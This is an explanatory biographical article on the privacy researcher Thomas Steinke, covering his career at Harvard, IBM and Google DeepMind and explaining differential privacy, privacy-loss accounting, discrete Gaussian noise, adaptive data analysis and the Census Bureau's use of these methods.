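# Thomas Steinke: from theoretical computer science at Harvard to privacy research at Google DeepMind

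## Who is Thomas Steinke, and what problem does he work on?

Thomas Steinke is a computer scientist from New Zealand who works on differential privacy, the mathematical theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one person in its data. Most of his papers prove either that an algorithm protects the people in a dataset or that no algorithm could give more accurate answers with the same protection. He reached a wider audience with award-winning papers at Google on measuring how much a privately trained model leaks and on recovering part of a commercial language model from its answers to queries.

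### Career

Steinke comes from Christchurch and, according to his homepage (Steinke, 2024), attended the University of Canterbury there before Harvard. His first paper, written with Raazesh Sainudiin in 2010, was about multiplying very large integers. A well-known fast method by Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen treats the digits of each number as a signal, converts both signals into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies the frequencies and converts the result back. Ordinary hardware rounds slightly at every step, and enough rounding produces a wrong digit. Steinke and Sainudiin used interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that must contain the true value. If the final range contains only one whole number, that number must be correct. Steinke's entry in the computer science bibliography DBLP, *Thomas Steinke 0002*, lists a journal version from 2013.

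Steinke began his doctorate at Harvard in September 2010 under Salil Vadhan, who works on computational complexity, cryptography and data privacy, and finished in July 2016. Vadhan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) gives his thesis title as *Upper and Lower Bounds for Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis* and lists a Lord Rutherford Memorial Fellowship and two certificates of distinction in teaching for him. His first Harvard papers deal with online learning, finding the heaviest items in a stream of data, and pseudorandomness, the study of how programs can run using very few truly random bits. The first privacy paper in his DBLP entry dates from 2014. He wrote it with Jonathan Ullman, an earlier student of Vadhan's. Ullman and Mark Bun, another of Vadhan's students, became two of his most regular co-authors.

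Steinke also took part in Harvard's Privacy Tools project, including its work on differential privacy and its meetings on de-identification. According to the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Thomas Steinke*, he mentored visiting undergraduates there in the summers of 2014 and 2015. He was later one of nine authors of a paper on reconciling computer scientists' and lawyers' ideas of privacy. Vadhan notes that the paper shared the 2019 Caspar Bowden Award for research on privacy technology.

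He went from Harvard to IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, where he was a postdoctoral researcher in 2017, according to the *About the Authors* note for one of his papers in the journal *Theory of Computing*. He stayed at IBM until 2020 and then joined Google, according to the biography for his talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Differentially Private Machine Learning*. In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, where Steinke became a senior research scientist. His co-author Matthew Jagielski reports that two of Steinke's papers on privacy audits won conference awards that year.

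Steinke appears to have left Google DeepMind. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025), accepted for the 2026 COLT conference on learning theory, lists Google DeepMind as his affiliation. But in a social-media post of about August 2026, Steinke wrote that he was no longer at Google. He was reacting to the news that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as Google DeepMind's chief executive, which *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 August. The post is the more reliable source, because an affiliation on a paper can easily be months out of date. Steinke did not say in it where he went next.

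Alongside his research, Steinke writes for the website of the differential privacy research community. He has published tutorials there, and in May 2025 he reposted an open problem he had first published in 2019. In January 2026 he posted the call for papers for TPDP, the field's workshop on theory and practice. The organisers set that year's meeting for 1 and 2 June in Boston, according to TPDP's *Workshop Information*.

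### Why removing names does not protect people

People can sometimes be identified from shared data even after their names are deleted. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search logs with numbers in place of user names. People search for their own towns, relatives and illnesses, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified a user from the searches alone. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* (2022), a reading list for a course on differential privacy, assigns the reporters' article together with one on Latanya Sweeney, who identified volunteers in the Personal Genome Project by name.

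Netflix had a similar experience after it released film ratings without names for a prize contest. Researchers matched some of the ratings to reviews that people had posted publicly elsewhere. Roth (2017) lists the consequences for both companies in *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*. Users sued AOL for $5,000 each, and the company dismissed its director of research. A class action against Netflix sought $2,000 for each of two million subscribers. Netflix settled the suit and cancelled a second contest.

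In both cases, the problem was that a few ordinary facts combined to fit only one person. Nobody can list in advance which facts an attacker might already have.

Publishing only totals and averages does not solve this either. Suppose a firm announces an average salary of $50,000 across ten employees, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $52,000 across eleven. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $72,000. In genetics, institutions used to publish how common each genetic variant was in a group of patients with a particular disease. Someone who already has a person's DNA can compare it with those frequencies at many thousands of positions. Each comparison reveals almost nothing, but together they can show whether that person was in the group, and so whether he or she has the disease. Researchers call this membership inference. Roth notes that the US National Human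 Genome Research Institute responded by restricting access to pooled data that had been public.

### What differential privacy promises

The salary example suggests what to ask for. The attacker learned something because the published number depended heavily on whether one person was in the data. Differential privacy limits that dependence directly. Let $M$ be an algorithm that uses some randomness, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. Then $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set $T$ of possible outputs,

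$$P[M(x) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in T] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. A result that would appear 10% of the time without your data must appear between 3.7% and 27% of the time with it. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that you are in the dataset can end up at most 73% sure, whatever else they know. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52.5%. At ε = 10 the probability of an output can change by a factor of roughly 22,000, so the mathematical guarantee alone is very weak, which is one reason people argue about what ε a given system really has.

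The δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but nobody would call it private. Practitioners therefore want δ to be well below 1/n.

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of their own data being in a study, but still lets the study find things out about people in general. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, for example, differential privacy does not stop an insurer from drawing conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

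### Adding the right amount of noise

The simplest way to meet the definition is to compute the true answer and add random noise. How much noise depends on the sensitivity of the function, the most that one person's data can change its value. Steinke and Steinke write it as

$$\Delta_f = \sup_{x,x'} |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

where the supremum runs over all pairs of datasets that differ by one person. A count of how many people have diabetes has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity unless someone first caps the incomes.

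Noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with scale $\Delta_f/\varepsilon$ gives a guarantee with δ = 0. The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise instead. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta_f \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. For a single count, with ε = 0.5 and δ equal to one in a million, this comes to about 10.6. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of 100,000 people and ruins a count of 15.

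Laplace noise would be better for that single count, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The Gaussian mechanism is better for releasing many answers at once, because its noise depends on the straight-line distance that one person can move the whole list of answers. With 1,000 counts, each of which one person can change by 1, Laplace noise must be scaled to the total change of 1,000, so its standard deviation is about 2,800 on every count. The straight-line distance is only the square root of 1,000, about 32, so Gaussian noise of about 335 per count is enough. This difference matters a great deal when training a model, which means releasing lists of millions of numbers.

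Both methods assume that the sensitivity is known and not huge. The median of a list of numbers has unbounded sensitivity because one extra value can move it any distance in a contrived dataset, although it would barely shift in most real datasets. Other functions are too complicated to analyse. Steinke and Steinke give the example of training a machine learning model on the data and returning the label it predicts for one fixed input. An older method, sample-and-aggregate, splits the people into separate groups, runs the function on each group and combines the answers privately. Each person can then affect only one answer, but each run uses only a small part of the data.

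Their alternative is to let the groups overlap. In the simplest version, the function answers yes or no. The method splits the data into 12 parts and runs the function on all 66 pairs of parts, so each run uses a sixth of the data, compared with an eleventh under the older method at the same setting. It then finds the smallest number of parts that must be removed to eliminate every "yes". This number is 0 if all the answers are no and 11 if all are yes. Each person's data is in only one part, so one person can change the number by at most 1. The number therefore has sensitivity 1, and adding ordinary noise is enough to protect privacy. The method needs 66 runs instead of 11, and finding the smallest number becomes a hard computational problem as the number of parts grows. Steinke and Steinke also prove that, for a function about which nothing is known, no method can make the same use of the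 data with many fewer runs.

### Repeated use, and training a model

Noise protects a single answer, but people rarely ask for only one. Someone who gets the same noisy count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and remove nine tenths of the noise. Composition describes how privacy loss adds up over repeated answers. The basic rule is to add the ε's and the δ's, so ten computations at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. This rule is safe but often greatly overestimates the loss over thousands of steps, and Steinke became known among specialists partly for concentrated differential privacy, which tracks the total more tightly. Processing an answer further adds no privacy loss as long as nobody goes back to the original data.

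DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, combines all of these pieces. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters to reduce its error) and takes a small step. The private version changes this as follows:

1. Pick the batch at random, including each example independently with some small probability.
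2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, replacing $g_i$ with $g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$. Short gradients stay as they are and long ones shrink.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, update the model with the result, and start again with a new batch.

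Clipping limits the sum's sensitivity, so one example can move it by at most $C$. Without clipping, one strange example could produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. With it, each step is an instance of the Gaussian mechanism. Choosing the batch at random also helps, because an attacker cannot know whether a given example was used in a given step. If each example is included with probability 1%, a step that would have ε = 1 on its own has an ε of only about 0.017. Composition over all the steps gives the ε and δ for the whole run. The same ε and δ apply however the finished model is used, since using it is only further processing.

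The guarantee covers even an attacker who sees the model after every step, though most real attackers see less. The added noise also makes the model less accurate. With a batch of 1,000 examples and $C$ = 1, the clipped gradients add up to a vector of length at most 1,000. With σ = 1 and a million parameters, the noise vector is about as long. Larger batches reduce this loss of accuracy, and so does starting from a model already trained on public data. If each example is one document, DP-SGD protects individual documents, and a person who wrote hundreds of them gets a much weaker guarantee.

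### Public remarks on AI

Steinke has said little in public about AI outside his research, and no statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk is traceable to him. His social-media posts from 2025 are mostly about mathematics, such as proofs of inequalities, integrals, and a method for generating Laplace noise from four Gaussian numbers. On 9 October 2025, however, he compared the AI boom to the dotcom bubble. He wrote that the internet did transform the economy, but there was still a bubble. Companies eventually made a lot of money from the internet, he wrote, though not necessarily the ones people had expected. He gave the network equipment maker Cisco as an example.

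## What did his doctoral work show about randomness, privacy and false discoveries?

Steinke began at Harvard with pseudorandomness, Vadhan's own subject, then moved to privacy and later to statistics. He carried some of the mathematics from each topic to the next. Jonathan Ullman worked with him on most of the papers about privacy and statistics.

### Random bits for computations with little memory

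A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short string of truly random bits, called the seed, into a long string of n bits. The long string cannot be truly random, but a limited class of computations should behave almost exactly as it would on random bits. For computations with little memory, theorists hope for a seed of only about log n bits. A computer could then try every seed in turn, which would prove that randomness never saves more than a constant factor of memory.

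The usual model of a small-memory computation is a branching program. It reads each of n bits once, one at a time, and between bits it stores only which of w states it is in, where w is called its width. A program of width 3 stores less than two bits, but it can check whether the number of ones is a multiple of 3, which is enough to make the proofs for width 2 fail.

Steinke, Vadhan and Wan (2014), in *Pseudorandomness and Fourier Growth Bounds for Width 3 Branching Programs*, proved that a seed of O(log³ n · log log n) bits is enough for width 3 branching programs. Their generator works for any fixed order in which the program reads the bits. The best earlier generator for this setting needed about √n bits. Noam Nisan's classic generator needs only about log² n, but its proof relies on the program reading the bits in sequence. The new bound grows more slowly than √n, but even ignoring constants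 and the log log n factor, it is smaller only when n exceeds several hundred million.

They took the generator, with few changes, from earlier work on simpler formulas. The new part was a bound on the program's Fourier coefficients. The coefficient for a set of positions measures how strongly the program's output correlates with whether those positions hold an odd or even number of ones. For sets of k positions, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most n² · (O(log n))^k. Omer Reingold, Steinke and Vadhan had already shown that when these sums grow like c^k, a seed of about c · log² n bits is enough. Here c is about log n, so the seed needs about log³ n bits.

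### Finding a person in published averages

Steinke and Ullman used Fourier analysis again to study fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to catch people who pirate films and software. A company puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy. Several customers may mix their copies to disguise the pattern, but wherever all their copies have the same mark, the pirated copy has it too. With a good code, the company can still identify at least one of those customers.

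In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) used these codes to prove limits on private algorithms. The people in a dataset correspond to the pirates, their attributes to the watermarks, and the published averages to the pirated copy. If everyone in the data has an attribute, an accurate average has to reflect it. Accurate averages of enough attributes therefore reveal that at least one particular person is in the dataset.

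Those proofs needed an artificial population whose averages the attacker knew exactly. *Robust traceability from trace amounts* (2015), which Steinke wrote with Dwork, Smith, Ullman and Vadhan, describes an attack that needs much less. The attacker has the published averages, the target's data, and the data of one other person from the same population for reference. Each attribute is +1 or −1. The attacker multiplies each of the target's attributes by the corresponding published average, adds up the products, and does the same for the reference person. If the target's total is higher by more than a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target was in the dataset. The threshold is √(8d ln(1/δ)), where d is the number of attributes and δ is the probability of wrongly accusing an outsider.

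This works because each person in the data pulls every average slightly towards their own value. With n people and d attributes, the pull adds roughly d/n to a member's total, while chance differences between two people grow only like √d. The pull exceeds these differences once d is larger than about n² log(1/δ). For example, suppose the exact averages of a million attributes are released for 50 people, from a population whose true averages are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A member's total then exceeds the reference person's by about 13,000 on average, well above the threshold of about 7,400 for δ = 0.001.

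The attack works even when the averages are quite wrong. Dwork and colleagues allow each average a constant bias, which does not have to shrink as the dataset grows. For the evenly spread population, the attack can tolerate a bias of a third on the scale from −1 to 1, but it is then only guaranteed to find one member. If the averages are accurate to within α and the attacker has somewhat more than 1/α² reference people, about α²n² attributes are enough to find around 1/α² members.

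The proof assumes that attributes are independent in the population. Neighbouring genetic variants are not independent, so the false-accusation rate might be higher on real genomes. The population's averages must also be hard to guess, because a publisher who already knew them could print them without looking at the data, and nobody could then be traced.

A publisher can add enough noise for differential privacy and still release roughly n² averages with useful accuracy. The attack starts to work at roughly the same number of averages. Stopping even this simple attack therefore requires giving up about as much accuracy as differential privacy does.

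### False discoveries from reused data

The same tools also apply to a statistical problem that arises even when the data isn't about people. For example, 100 people might each have a random label of +1 or −1 and 1,000 features that are also random +1s or −1s. No feature predicts the labels, but by chance a typical one agrees with them for about 54 people, or for about 46. An analyst checks every feature against the labels, flips those that agree less than half the time, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. For a given person in the sample, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by about 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The vote is therefore right for about 99% of the sample, but for new people it is right only 50% of the time.

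The usual correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, does not catch this. It makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. A rule fixed in advance has less than one chance in 10²⁸ of matching 99 or more of 100 random labels, so the vote easily passes a correction for 1,001 tests. The correction fails because the analyst built the last test from the answers to the first 1,000. A separate test set has the same weakness if the analyst keeps reusing it.

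This is a form of Freedman's paradox. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates it with a model of blood pressure built from hundreds of dietary variables. The effect also appears with fewer questions. In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) describes an analyst who tests about as many random features as there are data points and keeps only the better half. The vote then seems to be right 67% of the time. Research groups do something similar when they publish one after another on a shared dataset, as do competitors who adjust their entries to a leaderboard.

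### How many questions a sample can answer

In the formal version, an algorithm holds n random samples from a population. An analyst asks it for the population averages of k quantities, one at a time, and may choose each quantity after seeing the earlier answers. The algorithm succeeds if every answer is within α of the true average.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and four co-authors discovered that adding noise to the answers helps. It makes them less accurate for the sample but can make them more accurate for the population. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, whose authors include Steinke and Ullman, reduced the number of samples this needs from about √k/α^2.5 to √k/α². They also extended the method beyond averages, to any quantity that one sample can change by at most 1/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison for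 averages is:

| Questions | Answers | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Sample averages | log k / α² |
| Adaptive | Sample averages | k / α² |
| Adaptive | Sample averages plus noise | √k / α² |

By these formulas, 10,000 samples with α = 0.1 are enough to answer about 100 adaptive questions without noise and about 10,000 with it. With noise, the number of questions grows in proportion to n² for a fixed accuracy.

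In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can do much better on arbitrary questions, assuming that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Secure encryption depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

In the proof, the population has 2,000n members, and each member's record contains a secret key. For each question, the analyst uses a fingerprinting code to assign +1 or −1 to each member, then encrypts that value with the member's key. The algorithm has only the keys in its sample, so it can read only those members' values, just as the pirates see only their own watermarks. The analyst then uses the algorithm's answers to work out who is in the sample.

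An ordinary code can be relied on to identify just one member of the sample. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code, which works like a company tracing people who pirate a television series. Each time the company identifies a pirate, it cancels that person's subscription and watches what happens to the next episode. After about n² questions, the analyst has identified so much of the sample that the algorithm can no longer answer accurately. Moritz Hardt and Ullman's earlier method needed about n³ questions because it had to start a new ordinary code for each member.

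Steinke and Ullman also proved a version of this result that does not rely on cryptography. If each record has about n² bits, even an algorithm with unlimited computing time fails after about n² questions. The limit does not apply when records are so short that the sample covers every kind of record well, because plain averages are then accurate.

So n² is the right order for a fixed accuracy. The dependence on α was less settled, since the lower bound on samples was only about √k/α, and Smith still described closing the gap as an open problem in 2017. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, in which an analyst knows the whole population and is trying to make the algorithm fail. A scientist without that knowledge may be able to ask far more questions safely.

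### Why privacy prevents overfitting

Frank McSherry first suggested the connection between privacy and valid statistics, and Dwork, Feldman and their co-authors proved it. The version by Bassily and colleagues is simpler and gives better bounds.

Suppose a differentially private algorithm looks at a sample and produces a prediction rule. Ana is in the sample. Swap her record for a stranger's before the algorithm runs. Because the algorithm is private, the swap hardly changes the probability of its producing any particular rule. The actual rule is therefore right about Ana almost exactly as often as a rule produced without her data. For that other rule, Ana is just another new person. The same reasoning applies to everyone in the sample, so the rule cannot do much better on the sample than on the population. On average the gap is at most

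$$e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta,$$

where ε and δ here refer to swapping one record for another. At ε = 0.1, with a negligible δ, this is about 0.105. The majority vote had a gap of 0.49, so a procedure that regularly produces such gaps must have an ε of at least 0.4. Steinke and his Google colleagues later relied on the link between privacy and generalisation to audit a private algorithm from a single training run.

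An analyst who asks many questions sees only private answers, so choosing the next question is just further processing of those answers. Composition then gives an ε for the whole series of questions. One person can move the list of k averages by a distance of √k/n, so the Gaussian mechanism needs noise of about √k/(nε). Keeping both the noise and the overfitting below α requires setting ε to about α and having about √k/α² samples.

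That argument controls only the average gap, but an analyst wants all the answers to be right with high probability. Bassily and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee with a thought experiment. An observer runs many copies of the conversation on separate datasets, knows the true population averages, and picks the worst answer from all the copies. This choice only processes the private answers further, so it is private too, and the observer cannot reliably find a badly overfitted question. If each conversation had more than a tiny chance of going wrong, one of the many copies would almost certainly contain such a question for the observer to find, so the chance must be tiny. Smith and Ullman still teach the basic argument, under the heading "Privacy prevents overfitting", in *Adaptive Data Analysis* (2025), a lecture for their course on privacy.

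### The cost on small datasets

The noise is a problem for small datasets. With 100 samples and α = 0.1, the formula √k/α² allows only one question. This is partly because the noise is scaled to each question's sensitivity. An answer about a trait gets the same amount of noise whether 1% or half of people have the trait, although the answer varies much less from sample to sample when the trait is rare.

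Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, scale the noise to the variance instead. For each question, their algorithm computes the sample average and the sample variance σ², then adds Gaussian noise with variance max(σ²/t, 1/T). They set T = n²/k and t = n√(2 ln(2k)/k). With 10,000 people and 100 questions, the noise is about 0.9 percentage points for the common trait and 0.17 for the rare one. Let

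$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{2k\ln(2k)}}{n}}.$$

The error in each answer is then roughly τ times the question's standard deviation in the population, or τ² if that is larger.

This helps with rare traits and with comparing two similar prediction rules, which disagree about few people. It does not help when the dataset is small. For the 100 people and 1,000 features above, τ² is more than 1, so the guarantee is useless. The bound also limits the expected error, and gives a weaker guarantee against rare large errors than an earlier, more complicated method by the same two researchers.

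In the proof, Feldman and Steinke measure how much the distribution of outputs changes when one person's record is removed, and average this over everyone in the sample. They point out that this average would be a bad definition of privacy. An algorithm could protect 99 people very well and expose the hundredth completely, with little effect on the average. But exposing one person doesn't harm a statistical conclusion, so preventing overfitting requires less than privacy does. Moshe Shenfeld and Katrina Ligett later found a necessary and sufficient condition for adaptive generalisation, but according to *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022), it had not yet led to new algorithms.

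### Conditional mutual information

Feldman and Steinke's proof uses mutual information, which measures how much an algorithm's output reveals about its input. An algorithm cannot overfit much if its mutual information is small compared with the number of data points. But mutual information can be infinite even for harmless algorithms. A real number with unlimited decimal places contains an infinite amount of information, so mutual information is infinite for an algorithm that publishes one such data point or the exact average of normally distributed data.

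Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by changing what the output has to reveal. Draw n pairs of points from the population. For each pair, flip a coin to decide which point goes into the training data. The other is a "ghost" that exists only in the analysis. Now show someone all 2n points together with the trained model. Conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount that the model reveals about the n coin flips. In symbols,

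$$\mathrm{CMI}(A) = I(A(\tilde Z_S);\, S \mid \tilde Z),$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the full set of 2n points, $S$ is the list of coin flips, and $A(\tilde Z_S)$ is the model that algorithm $A$ trains on the chosen points. Each data point now counts for at most one bit, however many decimal places it has. An algorithm that publishes k of its training points and reveals nothing else has a CMI of k bits.

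If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, the expected difference between a model's average loss on its training data and on the population is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{CMI}}{n}},$$

with CMI in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. For an algorithm that reveals 50 of its 10,000 training points, the bound is about 0.083. When the model fits its training data perfectly, a second bound of 3 · CMI/n applies to its expected loss on the population, and that gives about 0.01.

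Steinke and Zakynthinou show that several older explanations of why learning algorithms generalise also imply a small CMI. If a model depends on only k of its training points, its CMI is at most k log(2n). If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, its CMI is at most roughly ε²n. They also derive bounds from the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a family of prediction rules can fit. CMI makes it possible to compare and combine these explanations, which researchers had mostly used separately. However, the main bounds hold only on average, so they give only weak limits on the chance of a large error. CMI adds up over analyses fixed in advance, but for adaptive ones Steinke and Zakynthinou use a stricter variant.

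## How did his work change the way privacy loss is counted and noise is added?

Calculating the total privacy loss of many computations by summing their ε's leads people to add much more noise than necessary. In 2016 Steinke and Mark Bun published a more exact way to calculate the total, and most of Steinke's later work on noise uses it.

### Counting privacy loss

Adding up the ε's assumes that every result has the largest possible privacy loss. The privacy loss of a published result is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with your data and its probability without your data. This loss varies because of the noise. Some results are evidence that you are in the dataset and others are evidence that you are not, so over many results the losses partly cancel.

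Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan had used this fact in 2010 to prove that the total over k computations grows roughly like √k, where simple addition gives k. But their bound is not exact even for repeated Gaussian noise. And when the computations have different ε's and δ's, there is probably no efficient way to find the exact total.

Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed describing the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They required its average to be small, and large deviations from the average to be as rare as they are for a normal distribution. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds*, simplified the idea and fixed a flaw. Under the earlier definition, processing an output further could weaken the guarantee by a constant factor, which shouldn't happen unless the processing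 uses the original data again.

Their version uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions P and Q are:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_y P(y)^{\alpha}\, Q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The larger α is, the more weight goes to rare but revealing outputs. An algorithm M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and for every α above 1,

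$$D_\alpha(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')) \le \rho\alpha.$$

The privacy loss then behaves, at worst, roughly like a normal random variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

The Gaussian mechanism fits this definition exactly. Noise with standard deviation σ on a function with sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), with no slack at any α. Two computations with ρ₁ and ρ₂ have ρ₁ + ρ₂ together. Anyone who wants an ε can convert at the end, for whatever δ they choose:

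$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Suppose an agency publishes 100 counts, each with sensitivity 1 and noise of σ = 20. Each count has ρ = 1/800, so the whole set has ρ = 0.125, and ε is about 2.75 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the agency instead converts each count separately at δ = 10⁻⁸, each has an ε of about 0.305, and these add up to about 30.5 with the same total δ. Dwork and Rothblum's sharpened form of the 2010 theorem gives about 22.

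All three figures describe the same noise. The privacy loss has an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 2.75 is more than five standard deviations above the average and 30.5 is about sixty above it. An agency that knew only the simple rule and wanted ε = 2.75 would have to add about eleven times as much noise to every count.

Bun and Steinke also showed that a guarantee of ρ for one person becomes k²ρ for a group of k people. In the example, a family of four has ρ = 2 and an ε of about 12.5, so an outsider could learn a good deal more about the family as a whole than about any one member.

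The definition rules out algorithms that carry even a small chance of a complete loss of privacy. An algorithm that publishes one random person's whole record can pass the (ε, δ) test, but it has no finite ρ. This strictness also rules out some useful algorithms. Bun and Steinke proved that an accurate histogram over k categories needs at least about √(log k) people under zCDP, while under (ε, δ)-differential privacy the number of people need not depend on k. They therefore also defined an approximate version of zCDP that allows a small δ.

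zCDP also fails to capture the full benefit of training on random batches. In 2018 Bun, Dwork, Rothblum and Steinke published a truncated version that handles this better. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) compares the variants. Plain zCDP limits the divergence at every α, the truncated version limits it only up to a cutoff, and Ilya Mironov's Rényi differential privacy limits it at one chosen α.

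### Noise in whole numbers

These proofs assume noise drawn from a continuous distribution, which no computer can produce. A computer stores a number to about 16 significant digits, so its noise can take only certain values, with gaps between them. Adding those values to a true count of 10 gives a slightly different set of possible outputs than adding them to 11, because the gaps and the rounding fall in different places. If the published number belongs only to the set for 10, anyone can tell from its last few digits that the true count was not 11, however large the noise was.

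Mironov showed in 2012 that an attacker could use such digits to reconstruct an entire dataset while the system recorded almost no privacy loss. For Laplace noise, he proposed rounding and truncating the output, which somewhat reduced privacy and accuracy. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke reported in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) that the flawed methods still appeared in open-source software eight years later.

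Canonne and his co-authors avoid the problem by using noise that is always a whole number. In their discrete Gaussian distribution, the probability of each integer x is

$$P[X = x] = \frac{e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{y \in \mathbb{Z}} e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Discrete Gaussian noise can turn any true count into any integer, so no output can rule out a neighbouring dataset. Steinke and his coauthors proved that it gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), just as continuous Gaussian noise does, and that its variance is never more than σ². Counts are already whole numbers and need no rounding, but other values must be rounded before the noise is added.

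The computer also has to draw from this distribution without using approximate arithmetic. The method of Canonne and colleagues uses only random bits, integers and fractions. It relies on a way to flip a coin that lands heads with probability e^(−γ), for a fraction γ between 0 and 1, without calculating e^(−γ). The computer flips a coin with probability γ of heads, then one with probability γ/2, then γ/3, and so on until one lands tails. The total number of flips is odd with probability exactly e^(−γ). Charles Karney had published an exact sampler earlier, and Canonne and colleagues present theirs as a simpler, related method.

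The paper also contains a sharper conversion from ρ to ε. For the 100 counts above, it lowers ε from 2.75 to about 2.42 without changing the noise.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau was the main user of both ideas. In 2020 it still planned to use discrete Laplace noise, but it had switched by the time the results came out. Slides by John Abowd of the Census Bureau (2022) describe a system that counts privacy loss with Bun and Steinke's framework and adds discrete Gaussian noise.

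*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm made noisy versions of many tables from the edited census records. It then adjusted them to fit a few statistics that the Census Bureau had decided to publish exactly, such as state populations, and produced a new file of artificial records from the result. The exact statistics are outside the privacy accounting, so the guarantee does not cover them.

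The bureau set a large privacy budget. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* gives ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for housing. In theory, an ε of that size allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than 300 million. This total comes from adding the two ε's, and adding the ρ's first would have given a smaller ε. Using tighter accounting, Su, Su and Wang (2024) found in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* that between 8.5% and 13.8% of the budget had gone unused at each of eight geographic levels. The bureau could therefore have published somewhat more accurate figures with the same privacy guarantee.

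That use ended on 4 June, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect. The order covers every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) describes it as a ban on all "noise infusion", which the department imposed without public comment, bypassing the agencies' own experts. The ban covers not only differential privacy but also other kinds of noise that the bureau had used for decades. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the bureau added differentially private noise after the 2020 census.

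According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the agencies can now either publish coarser statistics or withhold them, and data experts expect neighbourhoods and rural areas to lose the most. Coarser tables have no ε, and someone may still be able to subtract one from another, as in the example of the new employee's salary.

### Sharing the noise among many phones

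Whole-number noise is also useful in federated learning, where each phone keeps its data and sends a server only an update to a shared model. With secure aggregation, the phones add random masks that cancel in the total, so the server sees only the sum of the updates. The sum can still reveal something about one person, so it needs noise. The masks work only on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Ordinary Gaussian noise is unsuitable because its values are not restricted to whole numbers.

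Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, have each phone do the following:

1. Clip the update to a maximum length c and rescale it to a grid.
2. Apply a random rotation, so that no single coordinate is large enough to wrap around.
3. Round each coordinate at random to a neighbouring whole number, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise.
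4. Add discrete Gaussian noise and send the result through secure aggregation.

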